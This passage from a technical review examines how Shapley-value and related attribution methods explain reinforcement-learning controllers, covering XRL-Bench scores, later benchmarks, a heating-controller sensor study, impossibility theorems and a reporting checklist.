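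Discrete actions make such jumps more common. When the braking controller goes from far-and-fast to near-and-fast, the value of distance for braking jumps from −0.25 to 0.5. The value of speed also rises, from 0.15 to 0.4, although the speed itself has not changed. Plotting the values for whichever action the controller takes would make the jump in speed's value larger, from −0.15 for not braking to 0.4 for braking. Explaining the same action throughout and plotting its probability above the Shapley values makes the jumps easier to interpret.

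### XRL-Bench

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compare seven explanation methods on four games whose states are lists of numbers. The largest is a commercial basketball game with 520 state variables and 52 actions. Every method ranks the variables in each state, and four metrics measure how the agent responds when the researchers alter the variables at the top or bottom of the ranking:

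| Metric | Alteration | Measurement | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | set top-ranked variables to zero | share of actions that stay the same | low |
| AUM | set bottom-ranked variables to zero | share of actions that stay the same | high |
| PGI | add small random noise to top-ranked variables | average change in the agent's output | high |
| PGU | add small random noise to bottom-ranked variables | average change in the agent's output | low |

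The final scores combine the results for every possible number of altered variables.

One of the methods, their own TabularSHAP, logs the agent's states and actions, trains a LightGBM tree ensemble to predict the action, and runs TreeSHAP on the ensemble. The resulting values explain the surrogate, but the metrics are computed by running the agent itself, so they test whether the surrogate's feature ranking also holds for the agent.

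DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values on the agent's network. Integrated Gradients adds up the network's sensitivity to each variable along a path from a baseline to the present state. TabularLIME fits a linear formula to the agent's outputs on random variations of the state. Perturbation Saliency and SARFA alter each variable and measure the response. The scores for two of the games are:

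| Method | Lander AIM | Lander AUM | Lander PGI | Lander PGU | CartPole AIM | CartPole AUM | CartPole PGI | CartPole PGU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.12 | 0.69 | 5.26 | 4.90 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.19 | 0.66 | 5.99 | 4.32 | 0.38 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.20 | 0.61 | 5.96 | 4.32 | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.20 | 0.62 | 5.93 | 4.38 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
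| TabularLIME | 0.32 | 0.47 | 6.18 | 3.76 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| SARFA | 0.39 | 0.36 | 4.95 | 5.17 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.38 | 0.35 | 4.85 | 5.53 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.57 |

Across the four games, TabularSHAP had the best score in seven of the eight comparisons that set variables to zero. In Flappy Bird, where the agent flaps about a tenth as often as it does nothing, TabularSHAP was the only method whose top-ranked variables affected the action more than its bottom-ranked ones. In the basketball game, it took 0.003 seconds per state, while GradientSHAP and TabularLIME took about ten seconds.

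On the noise metrics, however, TabularSHAP's ranking for CartPole would have scored better in reverse. Noise in the variables it ranked highest changed the agent's output less than noise in those it ranked lowest (0.45 against 0.52). Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that perturbation introduces, but setting a variable to zero is also a perturbation, and often a larger one. In CartPole, zero values describe a centred, upright and motionless system, so zeroing a variable also hides any departure from that state.

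Each pair of metrics favours methods that work in a similar way to the metrics themselves. TabularLIME learns from small random variations of the state and the resulting output for the chosen action. PGI and PGU also measure how that output responds to small random variations, and TabularLIME won four of the eight noise comparisons. Xiong and colleagues remark that good scores are likely when a method and a metric target the same action. AIM and AUM measure whether the chosen action stays the same, which probably helps TabularSHAP, because its trees learn to predict that action.

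The scoring also favours methods that produce negative values. Xiong and colleagues rank the variables once by value and once by absolute value, then keep the better result. SARFA and Perturbation Saliency produce only positive values, so their two rankings are the same and they gain nothing from the second.

Xiong and colleagues also report on a computer-controlled fighter in the game *Naraka: Bladepoint* that kept repeating a basic attack before a special move instead of going straight to the special move. TabularSHAP indicated that the main reason was a variable marking the special move as unavailable. This led the engineers to a programming error, and after they fixed it, the fighter learned the correct sequence.

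### Later benchmarks

Different explanations can get similarly good masking scores. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) applied three gradient-based methods to networks that plan vehicle routes. Altering the top-ranked item changed the network's decision about equally often for all three methods (the rates differed by at most 0.02), although the methods highlighted different groups of variables.

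Tests that follow the controller through a whole task are better suited to questions about return. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026) studies robots that act on camera images and written instructions. It removes the top-ranked parts of the input, runs the robot again from the same starting point and records the loss of success. Its ranking, calculated from complete runs, scored 0.81 on this test, against 0.67 for a ranking based on immediate changes in action and 0.28 for a random one. This supports measuring complete runs, but here too the highest-scoring method measures the same thing as the test.

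Another test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the controller. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) trains three agents to play the survival game Crafter with different preferences, such as seeking diamonds or avoiding attacking monsters. A language model reads a written explanation and predicts an agent's decision in a new state. The explanations draw on several tools, including SHAP and direct changes to the state. The benchmark treats the direct changes as inherently faithful because the agent's own decisions confirm them. It treats SHAP as useful but potentially noisy.

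*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test closer to the *Naraka* case. A code-writing language model tries to repair a deliberately broken agent with the help of an explanation method. One planned fault is a temperature sensor in a data centre that reads 5°C too high. The score is the repaired agent's performance, which the researchers would compare with that of agents repaired without any explanation method. They have published the design but no results.

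### Cutting the sensors of a heating controller

Stieger also used attributions to remove sensors from a controller for heating, ventilation and air conditioning in an office building. The controller is a neural network with 37 inputs, including readings of temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide and energy use in several zones. It chooses a control strategy, which is a discrete action, and sets targets for temperature, humidity and fresh air.

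Stieger ranked the inputs with Integrated Gradients, summed over the controller's training, and with decision trees trained to copy its recent behaviour. Both methods put carbon dioxide first, probably because it indicates whether people are in the building. Stieger then kept the nine most important sensors and replaced all other inputs with their averages over seven years, which reduced the number of sensors by more than 70%. Over the final year, the reduced controller compared with the original as follows, alongside a decision tree that used all the inputs:

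| | Nine sensors | Decision tree, all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Same control strategy | 97% | 90% |
| Average difference in temperature target | 0.75°C | 0.78°C |
| Average difference in humidity target | 3.4 points | 3.9 points |
| Average difference in share of fresh air | 4 points | 12 points |

The reduced controller's errors are lower than the tree's only in the averages, although Stieger describes them as consistently lower. The tree was closer to the original on six of the nine individual targets. In one zone, the reduced controller's temperature target was off by 1.23°C on average, against 0.45°C for the tree.

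This is good evidence that the network's output depends little on most of its inputs, at least in the recorded conditions, but weaker evidence that the building could do without the sensors. Stieger had no access to the simulated building, so the reduced controller never ran it, and nobody measured comfort, energy use or return. In operation, small differences in the targets would change later readings, and the errors could build up. The study also does not compare the nine chosen sensors with nine random ones, a comparison that would show how much the attributions helped. Integrated Gradients is not a Shapley method, so the result does not directly validate SHAP.

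### What the values cannot reveal about a change

Suppose the vehicle brakes near an obstacle at 25 metres per second, and an operator asks whether it would have braked at 15. It would have if "fast" begins at 12, but not if "fast" begins at 20. The marginal values are the same for both cutoffs, so the operator cannot get the answer from them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorems cover every attribution method that satisfies the Shapley axioms of efficiency (also called completeness) and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

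The argument also assumes that the possible models include some that behave alike near the explained input but differently further away, and that some reference inputs lie outside the region the question concerns. Neural networks easily meet the first condition.

A controller that observes only speed shows how the argument works. Let *p*(*s*) be its probability of braking at speed *s*. If half of the reference states have a speed of 5 and half a speed of 25, completeness fixes the value of speed at 25 metres per second:

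$$\phi_{\text{speed}}=p(25)-\tfrac12\big[p(5)+p(25)\big]=\tfrac12\big[p(25)-p(5)\big]$$

This formula does not depend on what happens at 24 or 26 metres per second:

| Probability at 5 | Probability at 25 | Effect of going slightly faster than 25 | Value of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | more braking | 0.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | less braking | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | more braking | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0.8 | more braking | −0.1 |

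A positive Shapley value for speed does not imply that a higher speed would make braking more likely, and a value of zero does not imply that changing the speed would have no effect.

Suppose someone looks at the Shapley value and answers "more braking" with probability *q*. If two controllers have the same value but respond in opposite ways, the answer is correct for one with probability *q* and for the other with probability 1 − *q*. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for a coin toss, so across the two controllers the answer is no more reliable than guessing. This is the worst case, and a trained controller might be easier to interpret. But in experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, inferences from these methods were also close to random guessing.

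The theorem limits what anyone can infer from complete and linear attribution methods, and would still apply if they all gave the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites it as proof of a different claim, that attribution methods must disagree with one another.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. A single run of the policy at 15 metres per second answers the operator's question. Broader questions need more runs. If 1% of the permitted changes would alter the action, 300 random trials have a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. Bilodeau and colleagues prove how many evaluations are sufficient for such questions. In one example the number is about 20,000, which takes 0.02 seconds at a million runs per second.

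*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved that when variables are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete, where a complete ranking puts every pair of variables in order. For example, one controller may read only the first of the two distance sensors, while an equally good one reads only the second. A faithful ranking must put a different sensor first for each controller, but a stable ranking must be the same for both. Only a ranking that leaves the two sensors tied avoids this conflict.

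### What a report has to state

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a ten-item checklist for studies that report attributions. Three items define the question: the model and its output, the definition and grouping of the variables, and the reference states. Four describe the method: the removal rule, the algorithm, the axioms it satisfies, and its approximation error. The last three cover the evidence: a check that the values change when the model's weights are replaced with random ones, measures of faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply.

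For a controller, six facts are essential. Here is how a report on the near-and-fast state could give them:

| Item | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Output | probability of braking | explaining a score instead can reverse the ranking |
| Removal rule | marginal, giving 0.5 for distance and 0.4 for speed | the conditional values are 0.475 and 0.425 |
| Reference states | all visited states, weighted by frequency | with only near states, the values are 0 and 0.75 |
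| Algorithm and variant | interventional TreeSHAP | the path-dependent variant gives 0.375 and 0.525 on Tree 1 |
| Error | none, because the frequencies are exact | with 100 sampled reference states, speed ranks first in about one sample in ten |
| Model explained | Tree 1, with 100% fidelity on visited and hybrid states | a surrogate may use different variables from the agent |

The error from sampling the reference states is easy to understate. The checklist's own example uses interventional TreeSHAP with 1,000 reference rows to explain a credit-risk model, and reports an exact computation with no sampling error. The computation is exact for those 1,000 rows, but a different sample would give somewhat different values. A report should therefore give this sampling error separately from any error in the algorithm.

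The checklist has an item for the model but none for surrogates. Researchers who run TreeSHAP on a surrogate could therefore name the agent as their model, and readers would not learn that the values came from a tree. Researchers should report how they trained the surrogate, how often it agrees with the agent, and whether they compared any of its values with values calculated on the agent. If they recommend removing a sensor, they should also report the controller's return without it.
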